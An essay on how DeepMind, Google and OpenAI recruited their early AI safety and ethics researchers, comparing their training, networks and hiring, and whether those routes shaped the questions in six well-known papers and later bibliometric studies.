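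Hassabis (2019) writes in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, who became its chief scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman helped hire for both the safety team and the ethics team.

### The first safety researchers

Around the end of 2016, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired three research scientists for its AI safety group: Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega. It was unclear when the group had formed, but Leike later recalled that it was very small when he applied and that DeepMind was just building it up.

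Leike, who is German, studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg and finished a master's degree in computer science. He then did a PhD in machine learning under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University in Canberra. After that, he spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led.

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he chose FHI because his PhD had been mostly theoretical and he expected to continue with theory. He changed his mind because few people were running experiments on safety and he found it easier to make progress by experimenting, which made DeepMind a better fit. He changed his method when he moved from a philosopher's institute to a company, but he was still working on the same problem.

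Krakovna came to AI safety through a different community. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she wrote that she studied mathematics, statistics and computer science as an undergraduate, then took a PhD that spanned statistics and machine learning. Her PhD was from Harvard, and she had also worked as an engineer at Google. As a graduate student she got involved in what she called the rationality community, which convinced her that the long-term future and AI safety were important.

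This led Krakovna to co-found the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with threats to humanity's existence. Her co-founders included the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. At the institute's events she met AI researchers and heard about the latest work. As a result, her thesis moved towards machine learning, and she ended up studying how people can understand what such systems are doing. She joined DeepMind's safety team after her PhD.

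The people Krakovna met influenced what she trained in. She was interested in AI safety before she wrote her Harvard statistics thesis on machine learning, and that interest helped determine the thesis.

Ortega had a PhD in machine learning from Cambridge. His research applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to how a system makes a series of decisions. Business Insider did not mention any ties he had to effective altruism or the rationalist community, though a short news story could easily leave them out.

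The three researchers fit the usual account of safety hiring fairly well, since all had doctorates in machine learning or a related subject. Only Krakovna has described the rationalist community as part of her route. Leike worked at FHI and wrote a syllabus that 80,000 Hours readers used, but these professional ties don't show that he belonged to a movement. There is also no sign that careers advice brought any of the three to DeepMind, though Leike was giving such advice by 2016.

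### The quiz and the shortage of candidates

All three founders interviewed Leike. He called his case somewhat atypical and attributed this to the team's small size. Candidates usually also took the "DeepMind quiz", in which interviewers asked many questions about computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning.

Leike gave no sample questions, but he listed some mathematics that a safety researcher who runs experiments should know, which may indicate the level of the questions. Such a researcher should be able to solve an integral, explain the central limit theorem (why averages of many independent measurements tend to form a bell curve), and know what an eigenvector is (roughly, a direction that a mathematical transformation stretches or shrinks without turning). Most graduates in mathematics or physics could answer such questions, but a historian or philosopher would probably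 need months of study.

Leike did not think safety researchers had to be mathematical geniuses. He cared more about whether they could think critically, come up with ideas and keep going when nobody knew the answer. He differed slightly from Dario Amodei at OpenAI, who told people to test themselves by rebuilding models from recent papers. DeepMind had research engineers who were very good at rebuilding models, and their work gave research scientists more time for the larger questions. Leike's own test for future research scientists was whether they became obsessed with puzzles in their spare time and could explain new ideas clearly.

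Amodei had said that many people were interested in safety but technical talent was scarce. Leike thought DeepMind lacked people with both the interest and the talent. It wanted to hire more researchers with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience, but too few of them were also excited about safety. He told Wiblin and Harris that hiring had been "quite difficult" and that the field needed people much more than it needed money.

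His other remarks in the interview help explain the shortage. Companies of all kinds were offering large salaries to anyone with a machine learning PhD, so people with the training had many alternatives. Those interested in safety often rushed to start research before they had built up the skills, and those who started early as independent researchers tended not to succeed.

The second group could catch up by earning a PhD, but that took years. Competition for PhD places was also intense, partly because many senior academics had left their universities, leaving fewer professors to train students. DeepMind had hired some well-known academics, and Leike sat across from two famous professors.

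Persuading people who already had the training would have been faster. Leike said that safety questions were machine learning questions and that researchers approached them with the same tools, so a qualified researcher could in principle switch to safety without going back to university. This may be why he spent so much of the interview describing safety as an exciting new area with many easy problems still to solve. The podcast's listeners were more likely than most people to be interested in safety already, and he ended by asking those who were really good at machine learning to work with him.

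### The people behind Ethics & Society

DeepMind announced its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017 after about 18 months of preparation, so planning must have begun in the spring of 2016, before Business Insider reported the three safety appointments. Temperton (2017) reported in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that the unit had about eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows, and that DeepMind planned to have around 25 full-time staff within 12 months. IBTimes UK gave the same numbers, but those in both articles probably came from the company.

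The unit's two leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, already had ties to DeepMind. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) describes Harding as a former policy manager at the company and Legassick as a policy adviser to it. Temperton called Legassick a technology consultant.

Harding had a first-class degree in modern history from Oxford and had held a fellowship at Harvard, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. She then entered British politics as a special adviser (a minister's political aide) to Nick Clegg when he was deputy prime minister, and later became Google's head of security policy in Europe. Her years in those jobs were probably a stronger qualification for the ethics unit than her degree.

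Insiders had an advantage at DeepMind, as they did at Salesforce, where Kathy Baxter proposed her own post. Baxter had spent years studying how people used products, while Harding had experience dealing with governments. That experience suited DeepMind's plans for the ethics unit, which was meant to pay for outside research and work with think tanks and academics as well as advise the company's own engineers.

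Suleyman was the unit's main public advocate. He had dropped out of Oxford at 19 and founded a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He had also advised Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, and worked for the United Nations, the Dutch government and the environmental charity WWF. When he told Temperton where the idea for the unit came from, he began with these seven or eight years as an activist.

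DeepMind also faced public criticism over patient data. Britain's data protection regulator had found that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the details of 1.6 million patients for an app to detect kidney injury. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and its rules on patient data were. Temperton suggested that the new unit could spot similar problems in future, but Suleyman did not present it as a response to the case. Metcalf, Moss and boyd found that outside pressure had led to most ethics owners' jobs, and it may have contributed to the creation of DeepMind's unit too.

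The fellows made up six of the 14 people at the launch. A summary of the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) lists them all, though it wrongly calls Bostrom a physicist. They were:

- Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Manchester
- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist and senior UN adviser
- Edward Felten, a professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton
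- Christiana Figueres, an international diplomat and expert on climate change
- James Manyika, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey
- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led FHI

The fellows had signed no confidentiality agreements. Coyle told Temperton that she could say what she liked and that her duties were to review research, attend workshops and give feedback. She also said that universities and most research funders reward people for staying within one discipline, which makes it hard to study AI from several sides at once. She saw this as a reason for scholars to join a unit like DeepMind's, which could bring economists, philosophers and computer scientists together to work on the same question.

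Suleyman said that DeepMind needed "the very best anthropologists, sociologists" on its staff, along with specialists in autonomous weapons and in bias. He wanted them to work beside the engineers and comment on projects, because he thought engineers would not learn the same critical habits from reading a paper published elsewhere. Legassick and Harding named several people whose work they admired, including Julia Angwin, for her study of racism in criminal justice algorithms, and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, for their work on AI's wider effects on society. These statements closely match the usual account of ethics hiring.

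The staff whose backgrounds are public match it less well. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined in 2017. According to his biography, *Iason Gabriel*, he had a doctorate from Oxford, taught philosophy there, and had been a visiting researcher at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the World Bank. He had also worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, which gave him experience of practical problems that few academic philosophers have.

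William Isaac was a political scientist. GovAI's *William Isaac* lists a PhD from Michigan State University and a master's degree in public policy from George Mason University. Before joining DeepMind, he was a fellow of the Open Society Foundations, a network of charities founded by George Soros, and a research adviser to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which uses statistics to investigate human rights abuses. Of the organisations in the four ethics staff's careers, this group is the closest to a civil-rights organisation.

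None of the four is known to have trained as a sociologist, an anthropologist, a lawyer or a specialist in human-computer interaction. Suleyman may have hired such people later, or they may have been among the staff the press did not name. But the best-known members had backgrounds in politics, as an aide, a theorist or a researcher.

### Whether the unit grew as planned

The unit would have had to roughly triple in size, hiring about 17 people, to reach 25 full-time staff within a year. That would have made it about twice as large as Google's Ethical AI team was in December 2020. DeepMind does not seem to have published a later headcount, so it is unclear whether the unit met its target.

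*Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reports that DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of his projects. He ran the applied division, which sought practical uses for DeepMind's research in health, energy and other fields. That December, Hassabis announced that Suleyman was leaving for a new role at Google.

Hassabis thanked him for helping to start the company and for projects that saved energy in data centres, improved Android batteries and served patients and doctors. He did not mention the ethics unit, but this is weak evidence, since farewell messages are selective and Hassabis wrote in the same post that DeepMind recruited people with backgrounds in ethics and safety research. Still, the unit had lost the founder who argued for it in public.

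Ethics & Society's name and structure also changed at some point. According to Harding's Cambridge biography, she founded "Policy and Partnerships", a research and engagement unit that explored the real-world impacts of AI, and was its global head. Legassick and Harding had described Ethics & Society in almost the same words at its launch, so Policy and Partnerships was probably the same unit under a new name, or a large part of it.

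The name Ethics & Society remained in use elsewhere in the company. An undated job advertisement, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a team that advised other parts of DeepMind on the benefits and risks of their projects. Gabriel's biography lists him in an "Ethics Research Team", and another undated advertisement, DeepMind's *Ethics Research Scientist*, describes that team as publishing research and helping with training and reviews.

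DeepMind therefore seems to have divided the original unit's work among three groups, for outside relations, internal advice and research. The biographies and advertisements don't show when this happened or whether all three existed at once, and some of the names may have replaced others. If the unit did split, a single headcount would tell us little, because the planned 25 people could have been working in several teams.

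The safety team's name changed too. Victoria Krakovna's page at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists her on Google DeepMind's "AGI Safety & Alignment" team. She has stayed in the same field at the same employer, while Leike moved to OpenAI and resigned in 2024. Both teams were therefore reorganised, although the safety team's work is easier to follow through its name changes.

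### The hiring pipeline step by step

The teams differed most in training. The three safety researchers all had PhDs in machine learning or statistics. The two ethics researchers had doctorates in political philosophy and political science, and Harding had a history degree. No one on either team had a degree that obviously qualified them for a post on the other. When Wiblin asked Leike whether he had considered policy work, Leike said he thought the questions were important but that he knew nothing about policy or international relations.

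The leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, had technical PhDs and came to ethics through faults they found in their own work. Both had the degrees to apply for machine learning jobs at DeepMind. The best-known members of DeepMind's ethics unit came from almost opposite backgrounds, even though the two teams had the same parent company. One likely reason is that the teams did different work. Mitchell's team examined data and models and sometimes wrote code for product groups, while DeepMind's unit also had to run public discussions and give money to universities.

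This comparison therefore supports part of the usual account. DeepMind's safety and ethics staff did come from different disciplines, but the ethics staff came more from politics and philosophy than from the fields usually named. The contrast with Google suggests that a company's view of an ethics team's purpose could affect whom it hired as much as the team's subject did.

The two groups also had different contacts, with some overlap in Oxford. Before Leike joined DeepMind, he had written with one of its researchers, Laurent Orseau. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* records that Leike won a best student paper award for work with Orseau, Hutter and Tor Lattimore of the University of Alberta. It also mentions a paper he wrote with two researchers from MIRI, the Berkeley institute. At least one person at DeepMind would have known his name, although he did not say that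 this helped him get an interview.

DeepMind hired at least one more person from Hutter's university. Aslanides finished a master's thesis there in 2016 under Leike and Hutter, then joined the company in 2017. His web page does not list any safety work, so his hiring may show only that DeepMind liked to hire people with this training.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) remained close to the safety team after Leike left Oxford. In an advertisement for a technical safety researcher, which closed in April 2018, FHI mentioned a joint seminar and joint research with DeepMind. The post was open to people with a bachelor's or master's degree and some experience of machine learning publications. FHI would also consider exceptional candidates from subjects such as physics and neuroscience, and offered mentoring to those new to safety. A researcher without a PhD could therefore meet DeepMind's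 staff regularly and publish papers before applying there. The seminar may have been a result of Leike's move rather than a cause of it.

The ethics leaders' contacts were inside the company, in the policy offices of Google and DeepMind. Gabriel came from a university and Isaac from charities and human rights research. The ethics unit later built its own network. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, an undated page, lists the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity that promotes social change, among the ethics unit's partners. The unit supported both organisations in holding public discussions and citizens' juries, which are panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and then give their view. The page lists OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute and other parts of Google as the safety team's collaborators. A young researcher who attended one team's events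 would probably have met few people from the other team.

The third step, advice or an invitation, is the hardest to compare because published accounts of these seven people do not mention who first suggested DeepMind to them. Leike's appeal on the 80,000 Hours podcast is the clearest invitation from either team, and the episode's web page linked to DeepMind's vacancies. Legassick and Harding also invited readers to send thoughts and contributions, but did not mention jobs. The ethics unit had two insiders in charge and planned to add 17 staff, so it must have looked outside for most of its recruits, but how it reached them is unknown.

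### What the job advertisements asked for

Little is known about how DeepMind selected its first ethics staff. Leike described the quiz, which covered statistics and machine learning, as a usual part of interviews for research jobs like his own. It would have been poorly suited to assessing a former ministerial adviser for an ethics job.

Four later job advertisements give some idea of each team's standards. Two are for the ethics posts already mentioned. The other two are an undated Google DeepMind notice for an alignment research scientist and DeepMind's *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*. All four probably date from after 2020, so they are only weak evidence of how the teams first hired.

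| Post | Formal requirement | Other things that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research scientist | PhD in a technical field, or equivalent practical experience | Knowledge of alignment and a "real passion for AGI safety" were advantages |
| Safety intern | Current study for a technical PhD | Excitement about making AI systems safer |
| Ethics research scientist | PhD in a subject such as philosophy, critical theory, human-computer interaction or the social study of science and technology | Some familiarity with AI, and curiosity about AI ethics |
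| Bioethicist | Relevant degree or extensive work experience | Experience of including the views of historically marginalised communities |

Of the two permanent research jobs, the ethics post had the stricter academic requirement. It required a PhD with no stated alternative, while the alignment post was open to candidates with practical experience instead. By then both teams wanted researchers who could publish, but from different academic disciplines. The bioethicist's job was open to people without a doctorate, and its main duty was to advise colleagues in the life sciences.

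Both teams also looked for a certain outlook. For the alignment post, enthusiasm for safety was an advantage but not a requirement, which fits Leike's complaint that few qualified people had it. Krakovna described her colleagues as highly motivated to ensure a good future for humanity. She wrote that her own work might prove very important or "absolutely useless", because it tried to solve problems with general AI before anyone had built it, and she sometimes envied researchers who got quicker results. People who did not already care about the long-term future might have found this uncertainty hard to accept, so the work itself could attract researchers who did care, even if the interviewers ignored candidates' beliefs.

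Desirable qualifications in the ethics advertisement included knowledge of feminist methods and of participatory research, which involves the people a technology affects, as well as experience with AI safety and value alignment. The advertisement therefore treated questions that had once belonged mainly to the safety community as suitable for a philosopher on the ethics team.

### People with ties to both sides

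The overlap had begun much earlier with Bostrom. He had written *Superintelligence* and led the institute from which DeepMind had recruited Leike, but he also advised the ethics unit. He told Temperton that DeepMind was using the unit to expose itself to more critical economic and ethical views.

His presence makes sense because the unit's remit included managing AI risk and AI morality as well as fairness and the economy. DeepMind also had an older internal board for "ethics and safety", which included some outside members. Suleyman said that this board dealt with artificial general intelligence over the next 10 to 30 years. DeepMind therefore used "ethics" to include the distant future, which outsiders usually associated with safety.

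Isaac also had ties to both kinds of organisation. Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac* describes him as an advisory board member of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which fits the common picture of an ethics researcher. It also lists him as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studied how societies should govern AI. He may have become an affiliate after DeepMind hired him, so GovAI was not necessarily part of his route to the company. The affiliation still shows that a member of the ethics team could work with both kinds of organisation.

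Suleyman, one of the three founders, linked the two teams. He interviewed Leike for the safety team at about the time the ethics unit was being prepared. The differences between the two groups of recruits therefore cannot come entirely from the teams having different managers with different friends.

TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of the Guardian's June 2026 profile of Gabriel, reports that when he joined DeepMind in 2017, people who thought about the risks of AI were already divided into a safety camp and an ethics camp. For a time he was the only philosopher at a leading AI laboratory. His job was to foresee the ethical consequences of what the engineers were building. In 2020 he published a paper that tried to connect the two camps' concerns.

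This is a second-hand summary of an account given nine years later, when the camps' names were much better known, and hindsight may have made the division look neater. But Leike described a similar division at the time, complaining in his 2018 interview of "unhelpful polarizing" between people who wanted to discuss only self-driving cars and unemployment and people who cared about the far future. He was talking about the public debate, which he thought needed more informed discussion. Neither his interview nor TNW's summary mentions hostility between DeepMind's two teams.

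## Whether hiring shaped the questions each team asked

DeepMind's safety researchers and ethics researchers had trained in different subjects and knew different people. If this affected their work, their papers should differ too, and so should those of the teams at Google and OpenAI. Six papers from 2016 to 2020 allow a rough comparison. All six are well known and therefore not a fair sample of what the teams wrote, but each has a clear question, a clear method and a clear standard for what counts as an answer.

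### The safety papers

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues asked why a machine learning system might cause harm its designers didn't intend, and which of the causes researchers could already study. They sorted the causes by where the design went wrong. A designer might give the system the wrong goal. The goal might be right, but it might be impractical to check often whether the system was meeting it, as when a cleaning robot would have to ask people about every object before throwing it out. Or the system might have the right goal but behave badly because it had learned from too little data or the wrong kind.

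The paper reviews earlier research, describes imagined failures and proposes tests, but reports no new experiments. It looks for rules that researchers could write mathematically and test on a program. For instance, it considers penalizing a robot for any change to the room, to stop it from knocking over vases. But a robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. The penalty could instead apply only to differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

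Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy and the economic effects of AI as related problems of "urgency and great promise", and left them to others.

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked whether a program could learn a task when nobody knew how to write down a reward for it. The authors included researchers from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

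1. The program acts in a video game or a simulation of a robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network learns to give each clip a score that would explain the person's choices, and the program tries to earn as high a score as it can.

The network turns scores into predictions with a formula much like the one used for chess ratings. If two clips have total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 73 per cent. When people's choices differ from the predictions, the network adjusts its scores.

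With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as one that had access to the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in one game the program never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Continued feedback mattered, because when people gave it all at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

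Christiano and colleagues judged success by the game's score where there was one, and otherwise by videos of the behaviour. The people who compared the clips were mostly contractors, whom the researchers were not studying. The researchers assumed that a person would answer at random 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise treated the choices as evidence of a single underlying reward. That is reasonable for a backflip, but would be harder to defend when people disagree about what is good. Bo and colleagues make a similar point about the training methods now in wide use, in which people provide a signal for the program but are not themselves studied.

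### The ethics papers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked how someone who wants to use a trained model can find out where it works and for whom. Eight of the nine authors were at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. They proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each model, stating its intended uses, unsuitable uses, test data, and results for different groups of people. They wrote two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for a program that scores comments for toxicity.

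The paper recommended reporting results for combinations of groups as well as for single ones. It illustrated why with a lawsuit made famous by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others failed to convince a court that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. A face recognition program could likewise have tolerable error rates for women and for Black people but still fail badly on Black women.

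In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Alex Hanna, Emily Denton, Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud of Google asked what fairness researchers mean by "race". They drew on history and social theory rather than testing a model. They argued that researchers usually treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, although institutions and social relations create racial categories and change them. A person's own description of their race can also differ from what a stranger sees. They sought a better concept of race and advised researchers to explain how they chose and measured racial categories, study the processes that produce inequality, and consider the views of the people most affected.

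William Isaac, the political scientist on DeepMind's ethics team, wrote *Decolonial AI* (2020) with Shakir Mohamed and Marie-Therese Png. They asked how colonial power relations persist in AI and how the people who build it could foresee the resulting harm. They used post-colonial and decolonial theory to examine existing applications, then proposed three tactics, none with a numerical measure of success. Technical researchers should question the assumptions behind their work as they do it, learn from people they would usually expect to be teaching, and renew the emotional and political ties between communities.

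In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asked what AI systems should be aligned with. Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can conflict, though people often speak of them as if they were the same. For example, a smoker might tell an assistant to order cigarettes while also wanting to quit. Gabriel used philosophical argument to look for fair ways to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, rather than to prove which morality is correct.

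Gabriel also distinguished the modest aim of tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the ambitious aim of finding the best values for a whole society or the world. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) later used this distinction to discuss how to turn values into measurements.

### Similar training on different teams

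If training determined what people studied, researchers with similar training should have asked similar questions wherever they worked. "Concrete Problems" and "Model Cards" are a fair test of this. Machine learning researchers at Google helped write both papers, and both warn about systems that do well in the laboratory and fail elsewhere.

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment on this problem. Researchers would train a speech recognition program on standard recordings, then test it on noisy or accented speech. The program would succeed if it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. A program that often misunderstood Scottish speakers would therefore pass if it reported low confidence each time it did so. A model card for the same program would still show that it works badly for Scottish people, and a buyer in Glasgow might choose another product.

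These researchers had similar training but asked different questions. Their methods were close, as both groups wanted to run a model on test data and report numbers. Judging from this comparison, training seems to have affected how people worked more than what they worked on. Their training didn't match exactly, though, since Dario Amodei's doctorate was in physics and Chris Olah had no degree.

The researchers' contacts may explain more of the difference in subject. Mitchell and Gebru had found bias in their own systems and knew others who studied it. In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thanked Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. They had therefore discussed the work with people concerned about the long-term future, though they may not have shared all of those people's views. They also thanked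 Jeff Dean, a senior manager at Google who later recruited Gebru, so he had contact with both lines of research.

Some researchers took up questions more typical of the other team. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Roel Dobbe matched three of the five safety problems with real-world cases to find aspects that the original framework did not address well. Mohamed, a machine learning researcher, co-wrote both "Decolonial AI", which is about colonialism, and a technical paper, cited in "Concrete Problems", on how much control a program has over its environment.

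Bo and colleagues offer broader evidence on methods. They asked 93 researchers to rate how useful different methods, with and without human participants, were for studying four possible harms. For urgent, high-risk harms, researchers who study AI together with its social setting preferred methods with human participants by 0.74 points on the rating scale. Technical researchers also preferred these methods, but by a margin 0.32 points smaller. They also reported working with other disciplines less often.

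The survey is consistent with the idea that training shapes method. But it grouped people by research area, not by degree, so their preferences could also have come from colleagues they met after their training. Also, 77 of the 93 respondents said they belonged to more than one area.

### Two teams at one employer

Comparing two researchers at DeepMind holds the company constant. Leike and Gabriel both worked on how to give AI the right aims, but each asked the part of the question that his training had prepared him to answer. Leike had joined through machine learning and an Oxford research institute. He and his co-authors took a person's preferences as the starting point and asked how a machine could learn them. Gabriel, who had joined from political philosophy, asked whether preferences were the right target at all, and whose should count.

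This is the best evidence in the six papers that a team's recruits affected its questions. DeepMind's original safety team would have struggled to write Gabriel's paper, since none of the three researchers hired around 2016 had trained in moral or political philosophy. But DeepMind had also given the two teams different jobs, so a machine learning researcher on the ethics team might have felt obliged to write about values too, though perhaps less well.

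Gabriel drew on work from the safety community, citing a paper by Leike and others on learning rewards from people and a Future of Life Institute interview on moral uncertainty. He also cited "Decolonial AI" and political philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin. A year later, in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treated fairer algorithms and AI safety as parts of one problem. They pointed out that most technical work on alignment imagines one person and one machine, and argued that researchers also had to consider whole societies. Even when several contractors compared clips for the same program, as in some of the Atari experiments, they were teaching it a single reward.

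At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell called for safety teams to include social scientists, who would bring new questions about people.

### One team before and after it hired social scientists

Between two papers, the work on race by Google's Ethical AI team moved from measuring errors for each group to asking where the racial categories come from. "Model Cards" appeared in October 2018, a month after Gebru arrived. "Towards a Critical Race Methodology" appeared in December 2019, after Hanna had joined the research.

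This change can't be credited to the sociologist alone. Mitchell and colleagues had already cited Crenshaw and said their approach was inspired by intersectionality, the sociological idea that race, gender and other characteristics act in combination. They had also warned that it was "not always clear" how to label people by race or gender, or whether to do it at all. They advised developers to use people's own descriptions of themselves, or else to state that the labels recorded how someone appeared to others. Hanna and her co-authors later devoted a whole paper to this difficulty, which the computer scientists had covered in a paragraph.

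The new staff had the knowledge and contacts to do this. The paper cites sociological work on racial categories, including how researchers have measured race in Brazil. Its acknowledgements include Joan Fujimura, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Hanna earned her doctorate. A team of computer scientists would have been less likely to know which sociological work mattered or whom to ask for comments.

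The social scientists seem to have widened the team's range, and the older kind of work continued. Ben Hutchinson, who had co-written "Model Cards" and commented on Hanna's paper, led the 2020 study that measured how toxicity scores changed when a sentence mentioned a disability.

Two papers are weak evidence of a trend, and the team's leaders had lobbied for sociologists because they already wanted this sort of work. People outside Google were also asking the field to think harder about race. Hanna's paper cites a 2019 critique of FAT*, the conference where the paper would appear. A better test would compare this team with a similar one that wanted to hire social scientists in 2018 but was not allowed to.

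### Other explanations

An employer can decide what a team studies regardless of who is on it. Such decisions probably explain much of the difference between DeepMind's teams. They also help explain "Model Cards", since a standard form is useful to a company with many models. They explain less about why a team wrote one fairness paper rather than another, because Google's instruction to work on fairness would have covered both an error table and a history of racial categories.

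Where researchers publish could also matter, because reviewers reward the kinds of evidence they know. Christiano and colleagues presented their experiments at NIPS, where most papers report mathematical or experimental results. But "Model Cards" and "Towards a Critical Race Methodology" used very different methods and both appeared at FAT*, in successive years, so researchers at that conference, at least, had a wide choice of methods.

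Pressure to publish can still strongly affect individual researchers. One told Bo and colleagues that she wanted recognition for her theoretical work and feared that, if she studied people, her colleagues would dismiss the work as "woman" research. However, the survey's respondents rated the effect of publication concerns on their use of human studies at only about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding.

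Money can affect both what researchers study and how they study it. The Future of Life Institute supported Paul Christiano with a grant while he worked on "Concrete Problems" at Berkeley, but most of his co-authors were on company salaries, so the grant cannot account for the whole paper. Collecting quick judgments from people was far cheaper than studying them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant.

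The strongest alternative explanation is that people joined teams that already shared their interests. Gebru had written in her thesis that she planned to spend her career on algorithmic bias, and Leike had worked on safety at Oxford before he applied to DeepMind, so neither got their subject from being hired. But Catherine Olsson became serious about safety only after OpenAI hired her, and Mitchell may have turned to fairness only once she was at Google.

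Hiring can shape a team's questions by selecting people, even if they chose their subjects before they joined. If a company hires ten people who already study bias, it gains research on bias that it would not otherwise have had, although none of them changes subject. There is fairly good evidence of selection in these cases, but little evidence that the route someone took into a company changed what they cared about.

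### What later studies found

Two large studies have since mapped the wider fields. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers on other topics, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its mix of safety and ethics terms, and each author by their papers. The collaboration network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

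Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to work with others of their own group. They define it as the share of links between co-authors that join two people in the same category, and their figure of 83.1 per cent is this share. For comparison, if half the authors were in each field and everyone picked partners at random, the expected share would be 0.5² + 0.5², or 50 per cent. If 70 per cent were in one field, it would be 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent.

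These baselines apply only if the measure has two categories, and Roytburg and Miller also described 51 per cent of the authors in the network as mixed. But their other figures show that the count has two groups of fairly equal size. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent stay within safety, and the figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. For every 100 links between the fields, there are therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a field. Random mixing would give just over 50 per cent.

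This result is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively in one field. But an author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would count as both. The links between the fields must therefore come from authors who had published in both and were assigned to one, presumably the one in which they had published more.

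Shared papers also push up the share of co-author pairs with the same label, because each paper that two people write together counts towards both their labels. If two people write one safety paper together, and each also writes two papers with other people that are equally likely to be about safety or ethics, each has a 75 per cent chance of ending up with mostly safety papers. The chance that both get the same label is then 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent, even though neither prefers partners from one field. The actual share is still well above that, so the divide is probably real but smaller than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests.

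Other results in the study are also less stark than its summary suggests. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. This dependence on a few people was nearly as strong when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, at 52.9 per cent. Of pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 per cent could reach each other through at most five links, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. But the share was lower still, at 15 per cent, for pairs of ethics authors.

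Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied topics rather than people. They gathered 1,770 ethics papers, comprising every paper from the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. They also gathered 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, among them unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, and data that changes after training. Both fields also work on how to learn people's values and preferences, a problem that Leike and Gabriel had approached in different ways. The two fields often have different reasons for studying the same problem. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers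 want them to prevent the failure. Their methods differ more than their reasons. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

The two studies are compatible, because people can work on related problems without working together. The six earlier papers show much the same pattern, overlapping more in subject than in method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers over the years, though they suspect AI writing tools may be making all papers sound more alike.

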